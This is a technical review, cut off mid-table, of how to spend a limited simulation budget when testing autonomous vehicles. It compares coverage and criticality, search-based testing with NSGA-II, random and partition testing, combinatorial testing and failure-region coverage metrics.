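# Coverage versus criticality when testing autonomous systems on a limited budget

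## Testing an autonomous system with a fixed number of runs

An autonomous system senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and the software that steers an aircraft away from a collision. Before such a system goes into service, its developers look for situations in which it fails, mostly in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Even in simulation, they can do only a limited number of runs. This limit, measured in runs or hours of simulation, is the test budget.

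A tester can spread the runs over the whole range of situations the system might meet, which serves coverage, or concentrate them where failure looks likely or would do the most damage, which serves criticality. A single run can sometimes serve both goals, but usually testing a dangerous situation leaves one fewer run for the rest of the range.

Research in at least one part of the field has leaned towards criticality. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners at a carmaker, who raised twelve open questions about testing. Six concerned completeness, including which coverage metrics to use and how much testing is enough. The researchers then searched the literature on the two questions that the practitioners rated highest, both about end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. They selected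 16 papers on testing methods, all of which describe ways to generate critical scenarios, and one paper on how to argue that testing is complete.

### One test, from parameters to verdict

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car that should brake by itself. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023), an open-source testing framework, describes this situation with three numbers: the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 m/s), the car's speed (1 to 22 m/s) and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 m). Each choice of the three values is a scenario. All the scenarios within these ranges make up the search space, which here is a three-dimensional box.

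In one run, a pedestrian might walk at 1.5 m/s and a car drive at 10 m/s, with a starting distance of 20 m, which is the gap at which the pedestrian starts walking. The simulator places both on a straight road and sets the car moving. At every time step, it generates what the car's sensors would pick up, the driving software works out where the obstacles are and whether to brake, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. Without braking, the car would reach the pedestrian's path two seconds after the pedestrian starts walking, when the pedestrian has covered three metres. Whether they collide depends on how early the software detects the pedestrian and how hard it brakes.

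Sorokin and colleagues use each actor's position, orientation and velocity, recorded throughout the run, to compute two fitness functions, whose values a search later optimizes: the minimum distance between car and pedestrian, and the car's speed when that minimum occurs. A run is more critical when the distance is smaller and the speed is higher. Designers adjust such functions to the case. In one pedestrian test in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), the distance function gives better scores to collisions at the front of the car. An earlier study also scored the system's certainty that it had detected a pedestrian, but the replication dropped that function because the system it tested does not output detailed certainty data.

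A separate rule, the oracle, decides whether a run counts as a failure. The *OpenSBT* rule requires the car to make contact while still moving. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) counts any approach under one metre while the car is moving. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), which concerns a pedestrian-detection system, treats a scenario as critical if there is a near miss within one metre or half a second, but as a safety violation only if the detector also missed the pedestrian. A car that detects a pedestrian and hits them anyway is therefore a failure under the first two rules but not a safety violation under the third. These differences alone make failure counts from different experiments hard to compare.

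The failure region is the set of scenarios that the oracle fails. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) defines it formally. The search space is a set D of vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the fitness functions map each x to a vector of scores F(x), and the oracle O maps the scores to 1 (fail) or 0 (pass). The failure region is then the set of all x in D with O(F(x)) = 1. Testers don't know its shape in advance, and intuition is a poor guide to it. In the *OpenSBT* demonstration, a decision tree fitted to the results identified critical scenarios by a car speed below 8.33 m/s (about 30 km/h), although one might expect braking failures to occur at high speeds.

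Each run takes time because a detailed simulator has to compute vehicle physics and realistic sensor data while the full driving software runs in the loop. In *SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, a pedestrian test took about 30 seconds in the simulator CARLA, so three hours allowed about 360 runs. A simpler simulator, which gives the software the true positions of obstacles and approximates the car's motion, took about 16 seconds. A motorway lane change in the simulator BeamNG took 320 seconds, so six hours allowed about 70 runs. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) ran 36,000 simulations of intersection tests in around 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds each. Some testers save time with a surrogate model, a fast learned predictor of a test's result, and run in full only the tests whose outcome remains uncertain.

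### What coverage and criticality can refer to

Input coverage is how well the tests fill the search space. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives two ways to measure it. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test, so it measures the biggest gap. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all sub-regions, between a sub-region's share of the tests and its share of the volume.

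Tests can cover inputs well but cover behaviours poorly, where behaviours are what the system and its surroundings actually do. For example, a car might stop smoothly ten metres short in a hundred quite different settings. Corso and colleagues point out that some states are unreachable, so a tester who waits for full coverage of behaviours may never finish. One remedy is to track how much each additional test raises coverage and stop when the gain becomes small.

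Failure-region coverage measures how well the failures found represent all the failures in the search space. Computing it requires already knowing the failure region, at least roughly. Sorokin and colleagues approximated theirs by running a dense grid of tests, and they warn that this is likely infeasible for larger systems. The measure is therefore more practical for comparing methods in research than for a carmaker testing a new vehicle.

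Coverage can also mean the share of real-world situations that the tests represent. This depends on the operational distribution, which is how often each situation occurs in actual use. If a tester draws car speeds evenly between 1 and 22 m/s, about 65 percent of the tests have the car above 30 km/h. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, few real encounters involve a car going that fast, so the tests may represent the street poorly even if they cover the parameter ranges evenly.

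Diversity is how different the tests or the resulting behaviours are from one another. It is closely related to coverage, but one can rise while the other falls. In a *DiCriTest* (2025) experiment on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the measured distance between initial scenarios fell by 11.36 percent while coverage improved by 37.76 percent.

Criticality is also ambiguous. It can mean nearness to harm, measured by minimum distance or time left before impact, or it can mean severity. A car that hits a pedestrian at 15 m/s has about 56 times the kinetic energy it would have at 2 m/s, but the minimum distance is zero in both cases. Likelihood is a separate property, since a severe collision may require a combination of speeds and timings that hardly ever occurs. Neither fitness function in the pedestrian example measures likelihood.

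### The search loop

Random testing draws every scenario independently, by default uniformly over the search space. In adaptive testing, the results so far decide which test comes next. The kind that recurs most in this field is search-based testing, in which an optimisation algorithm uses earlier scores to find more critical scenarios. Most versions imitate evolution. For the pedestrian test with a population of 20, the loop runs as follows:

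1. The algorithm samples 20 scenarios. A common method, Latin hypercube sampling, cuts each parameter's range into 20 slices and uses each slice once, which avoids accidental clumps.
2. The simulator runs all 20, and the fitness functions turn each record into scores.
3. The algorithm selects parents by tournament: it picks a few scenarios at random and keeps the one with the best score, then repeats.
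4. It recombines the parents in pairs. Parents with car speeds of 8 and 12 m/s might produce a child at 11 m/s.
5. It mutates some of the children, nudging a parameter up or down by a random amount.
6. The simulator runs the children, the algorithm decides which scenarios survive into the next population, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget is gone.

A budget of 360 runs allows 18 rounds, and every round after the first uses earlier results. The fitness functions matter because an oracle's pass/fail verdicts alone cannot guide the search. A run that ends two metres from the pedestrian and one that ends twenty metres away both pass, but the first is probably closer to the failure region. Where failures are not surrounded by a gradient of near misses, the search loses most of its advantage over random testing.

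Recombination also assumes that a blend of two fit scenarios should be fit, as *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) explains. That is reasonable if the failures form one connected region, but if safe scenarios separate two failure regions, blending a parent from each may produce a safe scenario.

### Pareto dominance and NSGA-II

With two fitness functions, it is no longer obvious which of two tests is better. Suppose the system comes within 0.5 m of the pedestrian at 4 m/s in test A, within 0.8 m at 9 m/s in test B, and within 1.5 m at 3 m/s in test C. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every fitness function and strictly better on at least one. A dominates C because the system came closer and was faster in A. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since the system came closer in A but was faster in B. A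 test is Pareto optimal if no possible test dominates it, and the scores of all Pareto optimal tests form the Pareto front.

NSGA-II, a general-purpose optimiser, builds its selection on this idea. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) designed it in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. The algorithm sorts the population into layers. The top layer holds the tests that no other member dominates (A and B above), the next holds those that only top-layer tests dominate (C), and so on. Within a layer, it ranks tests with fewer close neighbours higher, using a measure called crowding distance. For each fitness function, it takes the gap between the scores on either side of a test and divides it by that function's range. The crowding distance is the sum of these values. Tests with the highest or lowest score on any function get an infinite distance, so they rank first within their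 layer.

A tournament in NSGA-II compares two tests by layer, then by crowding distance if they are in the same layer. After each round, the algorithm pools the 20 parents with their 20 children and fills the next population layer by layer, starting from the top. If a layer doesn't fit in full, its least crowded members take the remaining places. Because parents compete with their children, a good test can survive even if its offspring are worse.

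Crowding distance, though, compares tests by their scores rather than their inputs. A slow pedestrian who starts late and a fast one who starts early might both produce a pass at 0.5 m and 4 m/s. NSGA-II treats these two tests as crowded neighbours, even if different software faults caused the two results. It therefore keeps variety in how bad the outcomes are, but not necessarily in the situations that lead to them.

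Selection, recombination and the survival of good parents concentrate the budget, while the opening sample and the mutations spread it. If they spread it too little, the search settles on a local optimum, a scenario that is worse than its neighbours but less severe than failures elsewhere. This happened to one of the guided methods compared in *DiCriTest*, which spent much of its effort in unproductive parts of the space, though random testing found the fewest critical scenarios in that comparison. To counter this problem, one algorithm described in the 2021 *Survey on Scenario-Based Testing* restarts when its scores stop improving, using a new population far from everything it has already tried. How much such additions help is an open question, and in a valet-parking experiment Sorokin and colleagues found that NSGA-II covered the failure region no better than random testing did.

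### Four goals for one budget

Whether that result matters depends on what the tester wants to learn. Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals. One is falsification, which looks for any failure, so a single collision with the pedestrian is enough. This suits early development, when one crash gives engineers reason to revise their code. A variant in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) looks for the most severe failure instead.

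Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real use. If p(x) describes how probable each scenario x is, this means maximising p(x) over the failure region. A collision with a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace would then rank above one with a sprinter, even if the sprinter were more badly injured.

Of the testing goals, estimating the failure rate requires the most data. This rate is the probability of failure when situations come from the operational distribution. It matters to regulators and insurers, and Corso and colleagues tie it to acceptance and certification. A search cannot measure it directly. If NSGA-II produces 200 collisions in 360 runs, that does not mean the car fails in 56 percent of encounters, because the algorithm selects situations likely to cause collisions.

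A fourth goal is to find every kind of failure. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) argue that optimisers are poorly suited to this goal because they tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. They instead sample from the whole distribution over failures, p(x) restricted to the failure region. This still weights failures by probability, so a fault behind one real failure in ten thousand would seldom turn up among a few hundred samples, whereas failure-region coverage would count it by the area it occupies. Testers who want to find every kind of failure therefore have to decide whether rare kinds deserve equal attention.

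### How far random tests go

For random testing, simple arithmetic shows what a budget can buy. Let the failure region take up a share p of the search space. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a 95 percent chance, N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The table lists this minimum N for three values of p, with the time needed at the run lengths given above and at one minute per run.

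| Share of space that fails | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | At 30 s a run | At 1 min a run | At 320 s a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 2 days | 11 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 days | 3 weeks | 16 weeks |

Without guidance, the 360 runs in the three-hour pedestrian budget would very probably hit a failure region of one percent, but would have only about a 3.5 percent chance of hitting one of 0.01 percent. This difference is the main argument for guided search.

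Finding every kind of failure takes more runs than finding a given one. Suppose there are ten separate failure regions, each one percent of the space. With 299 runs, the chance of hitting a given region is 95 percent, but the chance of hitting all ten is only about 60 percent. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 525 runs.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs still. With plain random sampling, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so reducing it to ten percent takes about a hundred failures. Delecki and colleagues used this method to get reference figures. For a simulated intersection crossing with a failure probability of 0.0002, they used six million runs, which took only 4.2 days because the simulator was simple. At CARLA's 30 seconds a run, the same sample would take more than five years. For a simulated lunar lander with a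 failure probability of 5.6 in ten million, they needed two billion runs and 520 days of sampling time. Importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous situations more often and then correcting the estimate for this.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure probability p when N runs produce no failures. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the largest p that would still leave a five percent chance of seeing no failures by solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/N. Surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients. After 360 runs without a failure, the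 bound is 3/360, or one failure in 120 encounters, with 95 percent confidence. Claiming a rate below one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million runs without a failure.

The number of runs needed depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues also quote Hoeffding's inequality, which requires over 18,000 clean runs, rather than 299, for a bound of one percent at the same confidence. It applies to a much wider class of problems, but it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare.

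3/N bounds the failure rate only if the tester drew the runs independently from the operational distribution. If the tester drew them uniformly from the box of speeds and distances, 3/N bounds the share of the box that fails, and a region that fills half a percent of the box could still account for five percent of encounters on a real street. An adaptive search that finds no failures gives neither bound, because each test depended on earlier results.

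## Spreading tests by rule: partition, random and combinatorial testing

Random testing ignores what the tester knows about the system, and an adaptive search depends on earlier results. A tester can also follow a rule set before the first run. In partition testing, the tester divides the search space into classes, such as motorways, junctions and car parks, and runs at least one test in each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace software engineers' dispute over this method to two books of the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, while the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

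### One test in every class

If all the inputs in a class behave alike, one test shows how the whole class behaves, so partition testing seems certain to beat random testing. Duran and Ntafos (1984) checked this by simulation in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*. In one set-up, they split an imaginary program's inputs into 25 classes of random sizes and compared the chance of finding at least one failure using one test per class with the chance using 25 random tests. They made the classes nearly uniform, which should favour partition testing. Each class had a 2 percent chance of having a failure rate above 98 percent, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9 percent.

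Partition testing was only slightly more effective, and 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests. Duran and Ntafos therefore suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective, since nobody has to spend time devising classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation, varying the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the failure pattern. Random testing was at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing in every variation.

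Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose there are 25 classes of equal size, and every input in one class fails while no other input does. Partition testing with one test per class is certain to find a failure. If 25 tests are chosen at random instead, they all miss that class with probability (24/25)^25, or 36 percent, so they find a failure 64 percent of the time. With more classes, and as many tests as classes, the figure stays above 63 percent.

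Hamlet and Taylor found that partition testing gained an advantage when they made the failure-prone classes smaller, so that random tests seldom landed in them. Random testing then became as little as 77 percent as effective as partition testing. Making the classes more uniform hardly mattered. They concluded that the advantage of partition testing comes only from running extra tests where failures can occur, and they proposed "suspicion testing", which gives more tests to routines that have failed before, that changed late in the design or that the least experienced programmer wrote. However, the imaginary programs in all these simulations failed on about 4 percent of inputs, a rate that Hamlet and Taylor themselves considered far too high for released software.

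### How to split twenty tests

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked with formulas instead of simulations. Let θᵢ be the share of inputs in class i that fail, and nᵢ the number of tests in that class. The classes do not overlap, and the tester draws inputs independently and uniformly within each. The chance of finding at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ,

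which for a single class is the formula for random testing. Whether partition testing does better depends on how well the classes gather the failures together. A class dense with failures makes partition testing much better than random testing, while classes that dilute the failures, and receive too few tests, can make it many times worse.

Suppose class A holds 90 percent of the inputs and class B holds 10 percent. One percent of all inputs fail, and the budget is 20 tests. If all the failures lie in B, 10 percent of B's inputs fail. If they all lie in A, about 1.1 percent of A's inputs fail.

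| Split of the 20 tests | Chance of a failure if all lie in B | Chance of a failure if all lie in A |
|---|---|---|
| Random over all inputs | 18% | 18% |
| 10 in A, 10 in B | 65% | 11% |
| 18 in A, 2 in B | 19% | 18% |

The even split concentrates tests in B, which helps only if the failures lie there. The tester need not be confident that they do. Compared with random testing, the even split gains 47 percentage points if the failures lie in B and loses 8 if they don't, so it does better on average when the chance that they lie in B exceeds about 14 percent.

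The split of 18 and 2 gives each class tests in proportion to its size, and it does at least as well as random testing in both columns. Chen and Yu proved that proportional splits always do at least as well as random testing. If class i holds a share pᵢ of the inputs and gets npᵢ of the n tests, the chance of missing every failure is the nth power of the geometric mean of the terms 1 − θᵢ, weighted by pᵢ. This mean is at most the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which is 1 − θ, where θ is the share of all inputs that fail. The chance of a miss is therefore at most (1 − θ)^n, the value for random testing.

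They later proved that no other split has this guarantee for every program. Weyuker and Jeng had already found the special case in which all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests.

Proportional shares are rarely whole numbers, so Chen and colleagues recommend giving every class one test, then giving each further test to the class with the fewest tests for its size. A tester with no natural classes can cut the space into as many equal parts as there are tests and run one test in each. In trials on published programs with planted errors, this method improved on random testing by about 7.5 percent on average and 27 percent at most.

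These gains are small, and Chen and colleagues do not present the proportional split as the best one. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are and want to avoid a bad result. The proportional split also offers little protection against failures in rare situations. If roundabouts take up 0.1 percent of a search space, they get about a third of a run out of 360.

### What a cleverer test may cost

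So far every test has taken the same time, however the tester chose it. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ask how much longer a well-chosen test can take before random testing becomes the better use of time. They compare random testing with an ideal systematic tester, which divides the inputs into classes where either every input triggers the same error or none triggers any, and never tests the same class twice. Each of its tests takes c times as long as a random one, because working out the classes requires analysis. Böhme and Paul also assume that the input space is finite, that the program always behaves the same way on the same input, and that nobody knows beforehand which classes fail.

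They measure progress by x, the share of the input space that lies in classes with at least one test. With k classes of equal size, the ideal tester reaches n/(ck) after n units of time. Random testing reaches about 1 − e^(−n/k), because more and more of its tests land in classes that already have one. If both are to reach x at the same moment, then

c = −ln(1 − x) / x.

This gives 2.6 for 90 percent of the input space and 4.7 for 99 percent. For classes of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper bound of 1/(ex − ex²), which holds for x above about 63 percent. At 90 percent the bound is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds and a systematic one more than 41, random testing should reach 90 percent first. In their simulations, the ideal tester often had to be much faster than the bound allows.

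Whether random or systematic testing finds more errors in a fixed time depends on how much time is available. In one example, 15 of 1,000 equal classes contain errors, and each test takes twice as long in ideal systematic testing as in random testing. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about eight errors on average and systematic testing six. Both reach 12 errors after 1,600 units, and systematic testing leads from then on. This suggests starting with random tests and switching once systematic tests are likely to find more errors per unit of time. In 24,000 simulated experiments, this combination roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods.

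*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul's original conference paper, adds that analysis usually takes longer for larger programs, so random testing becomes more efficient beyond some size. Driving simulators change this calculation because c compares the time for whole tests, including the time to run them. If a random test in CARLA takes 30 seconds, the bound at 90 percent allows a systematic test to take about two minutes, and choosing the next scenario seldom takes close to the extra 90 seconds. The bound matters more in a simple simulator such as the lunar lander in the previous section, where a run took about 22 milliseconds and selection could add only about 70. In a detailed simulator, the assumption of perfect classes is harder to meet than the bound, because nobody knows how to divide driving situations so that one test per class is enough.

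### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Studies of partition testing mostly score a set of tests by its chance of finding at least one failure, which can mislead a developer who intends to fix whatever the tests find. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) instead compare methods by the failure rate that remains after the fixes. They distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures wherever the tester suspects them, from operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational distribution and waits for failures to appear.

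Suppose a program has several separate failure regions. Region i contributes qᵢ to the failure rate in use, and each test hits it with probability dᵢ. After T tests, the expected failure rate is the sum over all regions of

qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T.

In operational testing dᵢ equals qᵢ, so testing tends to find the regions that matter most in use first. In debug testing the two can differ widely. If debug tests keep hitting regions that rarely matter in use, the team fixes one fault after another while the failure rate barely falls, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

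In another of their examples, one region contributes 0.001 to the failure rate and 19 others contribute 0.0001 each. Debug tests are good at finding the large region but almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, debug testing reduces the expected failure rate from 0.0029 to 0.00226, while operational testing reduces it to 0.0025. The two methods reach the same rate after about 1,318 tests, which would take 11 hours in CARLA. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, because debug testing has missed nearly all the small regions.

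The same formula shows how the budget affects the choice between concentrating and spreading tests. In an example with two failure regions, one causes ten times as many failures in use as the other. Each test has a 10 percent chance of hitting one of them, and the tester can divide that 10 percent between them. With up to 22 tests, the expected failure rate is lowest if the tester aims everything at the worse region. With 100 tests, the best division is 61 to 39, and with 1,000 it is almost even. Frankl and colleagues prove more generally that a single test should go entirely to the region with the highest failure rate, and that the best division approaches equal shares as the budget grows.

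Frankl and colleagues' model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes a whole failure region without creating a new one. It also ignores severity, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a pedestrian's death if both are equally frequent. They suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity.

Debug testing also gives limited evidence of safety. By the 3/N rule, establishing a very low failure rate takes millions of failure-free runs drawn from the operational distribution. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Designing better classes doesn't make up for running too few tests.

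### Covering combinations of conditions

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes some of the earlier findings that partition testing is inefficient. It also discusses choosing tests with methods from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with planning informative experiments. Combinatorial testing applies a similar idea. The tester lists the parameters of a scenario, picks a few values for each, and builds a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once. This is called t-way testing, and t is called its strength.

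Take four parameters with three values each: weather, light, the other road user and the car's speed in km/h. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 runs. Two-way testing takes nine:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road user | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Car | 30 |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Cyclist | 50 |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Pedestrian | 70 |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Cyclist | 70 |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Pedestrian | 30 |
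| 6 | Rain | Night | Car | 50 |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Pedestrian | 50 |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Car | 70 |
| 9 | Fog | Night | Cyclist | 30 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four parameters, and nine pairs of values for each, which makes 54 pairs. Each test contains six of them, so nine tests are just enough to cover them all. If the car fails whenever fog coincides with a pedestrian, test 7 will reveal it. The tests would miss a failure that occurs only when fog, night and a pedestrian coincide, because they contain just 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values and this isn't one of them. The guarantee covers only the listed values, so the tests would also miss a fault that appears only at 41 km/h.

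Higher strengths catch more complicated faults but need many more tests. Studies of ordinary software, such as servers and databases, have found that strengths of four to six are enough to reveal all faults. Nobody has established what strength is enough for automated driving.

### A comparison on emergency braking

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (2023), Klück, Li and colleagues compared combinatorial testing with a genetic algorithm and random testing on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system in a detailed simulator. All three methods used the same model of the surroundings, based on the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme. Each scenario contained one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians.

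Two-way testing required 978 tests, so the researchers gave the other methods about the same number. For the genetic algorithm, they combined six short searches. Each search began with 40 scenarios, ran for five generations and favoured scenarios with little time left before a collision. The researchers repeated the genetic and random procedures ten times each. They also ran a three-way set of 21,418 tests because the two-way set had missed one kind of crash.

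The researchers distinguished five kinds of crash: into the vehicle ahead, and into the front or side of either pedestrian. The table's figures for random testing and genetic search are averages over ten sets of tests.

| Method | Tests per set | Crashes, system 1 | Kinds found, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Kinds found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
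| Genetic search | about 1,000 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Two-way | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

Genetic search produced about five times as many crashes as random testing on the first system and nearly twelve times as many on the second, but few additional kinds of crash. On the first system, over 98 percent of the crashes genetic search found involved the same pedestrian, who enters from the right and may be hidden behind parked cars. Klück and colleagues explain that the search concentrates on these easy crashes, which makes it less likely to produce the others. It also covered fewer pairs of input values, about 76 percent on the first system, compared with 80 percent for random testing and 100 percent for the two-way set. Genetic search also had no coverage advantage over random testing in the valet-parking experiment, which measured coverage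 of failure regions instead.

The explanation is only partly convincing, however, because 97 percent of the random tests' crashes on the first system involved the same pedestrian, and random testing has no search to concentrate them. On the second system, front collisions with the other pedestrian made up 1.3 percent of the three-way tests, but none of the 9,780 random tests produced one. By the 3/N rule, their share under random testing was probably below 0.03 percent, so the combinatorial and random procedures must have sampled the shared model very differently. Some of the variety that combinatorial testing found may come from that difference rather than from covering every pair.

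The results for combinatorial testing also rest on very few events. In the second system, the two-way set found the front collision with the second pedestrian only once, and the researchers ran only one such set, so another set with the same guarantee might have missed it. In the first system, the car hit the vehicle ahead twice in 21,418 runs of the three-way tests and five times in fewer than 10,000 runs of the ten genetic sets combined. A kind of crash here is defined only by what the car hit and on which side, so a single kind may have several causes in the software.

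Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They see genetic search as suited to finding failures quickly during development, and combinatorial testing as suited to final assessment and certification, when developers need to show what they covered. Random testing may be enough early on, when a system still fails often. They add that a search that finds no failure supports no particular conclusion, whereas a combinatorial set with no failures at least shows that the system passed with every combination up to the chosen strength. That result applies only to what the model includes, and the model in this study left out road layouts.

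### Roads first, then the hardest situations on each

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) propose that testers first cover road configurations systematically, then select the most critical situations within each. They mention combinatorial testing as one way to generate these configurations. Random routes cover rare configurations poorly. For example, the ten maps built into CARLA contain only two roundabouts.

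The second step requires a definition of criticality that does not depend on how the tested car drives, so they compare situations by the safe responses available. One situation is more critical than another on the same road if its safe responses are only some of the other's. As the oncoming traffic gets closer or faster, fewer safe responses remain until there are none, and the most useful test is just before that point.

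Tests beyond it lead to what Li and colleagues call false rejection, in which a car fails because it had no safe option. They cite a manual review of accidents produced by the test generator AV-Fuzzer, in which reviewers blamed the other vehicles for 151 of 192 accidents. The opposite error is false acceptance. Suppose a car merges onto a main road at the same speed as an approaching vehicle, and the two collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If their starting distances from it differ by more than ten metres, the merging car passes the test even if its software ignores the other vehicle.

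Counting failures can also mislead. Of the 330 scenarios from another generator, DoppelTest, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct. The others differed from them only in objects that had no effect on the tested car's driving.

The main difficulty with the proposal is that most of the eight openly available autopilots Li and colleagues tested lacked the properties it relies on. Testing only the hardest situations saves runs if a car that handles those can also handle easier ones, which they call rationality. Theicon proposal also requires determinacy, meaning that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting state also completes it from every state along the way. For autopilots without these properties, a pass in the hardest case is little evidence of how they will handle the rest, so the tester still has to spread runs within each road configuration.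 In the *OpenSBT* demonstration, for example, a tester who tried only high speeds would have missed the critical scenarios. Li and colleagues recommend that developers build autopilots with both properties, but this does not help someone who has to test an existing one.

The framework also assumes that the vehicle has no defects and that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so it excludes situations that real cars meet, such as another driver running a red light. Li and colleagues can calculate the most critical safe test only for simple conflicts, in which the tested car has to give way to one other vehicle. Giving every road configuration its own set of tests departs from the proportional split. If most failures occur on ordinary straight roads, a tester who spends as many runs on roundabouts as there may find fewer failures than random testing would. The tester could not calculate a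 failure rate from the results without knowing how often cars meet each configuration and each degree of difficulty within it.

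## Automated valet parking: many clustered failures or fewer spread ones

In the emergency-braking comparison, Klück and colleagues counted the crashes each method produced, but they had no list of all the possible crashes for the two systems, so they could not tell how much of the failure region the genetic search had missed. Sorokin and colleagues made an approximate list of possible failures for an industrial valet-parking system, then measured how well the failures found by four testing methods represented it.

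### The test and the map of failures

The system drives a car to a free parking space with nobody at the wheel. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and follows a path planned in advance. In the test, a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle crosses that path from the right. Each scenario consists of three numbers: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds).

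As in the *OpenSBT* pedestrian test, the two fitness functions score distance and the car's speed at the closest approach. The search minimises both scores, so the speed has a minus sign. The distance score is also lower when the pedestrian is in front of the car. A run fails if both scores fall below set thresholds. The researchers used three versions of this oracle, each stricter than the last.

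To map the failure region, they took 25 evenly spaced values of each parameter and ran all 25³ = 15,625 combinations in the simulator Prescan. This took about 43 hours, although another passage of the same article gives 86.8. The failing grid points serve as the list of known failures:

| Oracle | Distance score below | Car faster than | Failing grid points | Share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
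| Loosest | −0.7 | 1 m/s | 558 | 3.6% |
| Middle | −0.8 | 2 m/s | 90 | 0.6% |
| Strictest | −0.9 | 2 m/s | 62 | 0.4% |

The grid is fairly fine. Neighbouring pedestrian speeds differ by about 0.06 m/s, and the researchers judged that a change of less than 0.075 m/s would hardly affect the system. The grid could still have missed a failure region small enough to fit between its points. With six parameters instead of three, the same resolution would take 244 million runs, or about 77 years at the same simulation speed.

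The researchers then gave each testing method a budget of 2,000 runs, about an eighth of the number used for the map, and repeated every method ten times. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that sorts tests by Pareto dominance, used a population of 40 for 50 rounds.

### Coverage Inverted Distance

To measure failure-region coverage, Sorokin and colleagues take each known failure, find the nearest failure that the method discovered, and average these distances over all known failures. They call the result Coverage Inverted Distance. If Z is the set of known failures and A the set that the method found, then

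CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ over z in Z of the distance from z to its nearest point in A.

Lower values mean better coverage, and zero means that the method hit every known failure exactly.

In a hypothetical search space with one parameter ranging from 0 to 1, the known failures lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Method A finds thirty failures, all between 0.1 and 0.3, including the three known ones there. Method B finds only two, at 0.2 and 0.8.

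| Known failure | Distance to nearest in A | Distance to nearest in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
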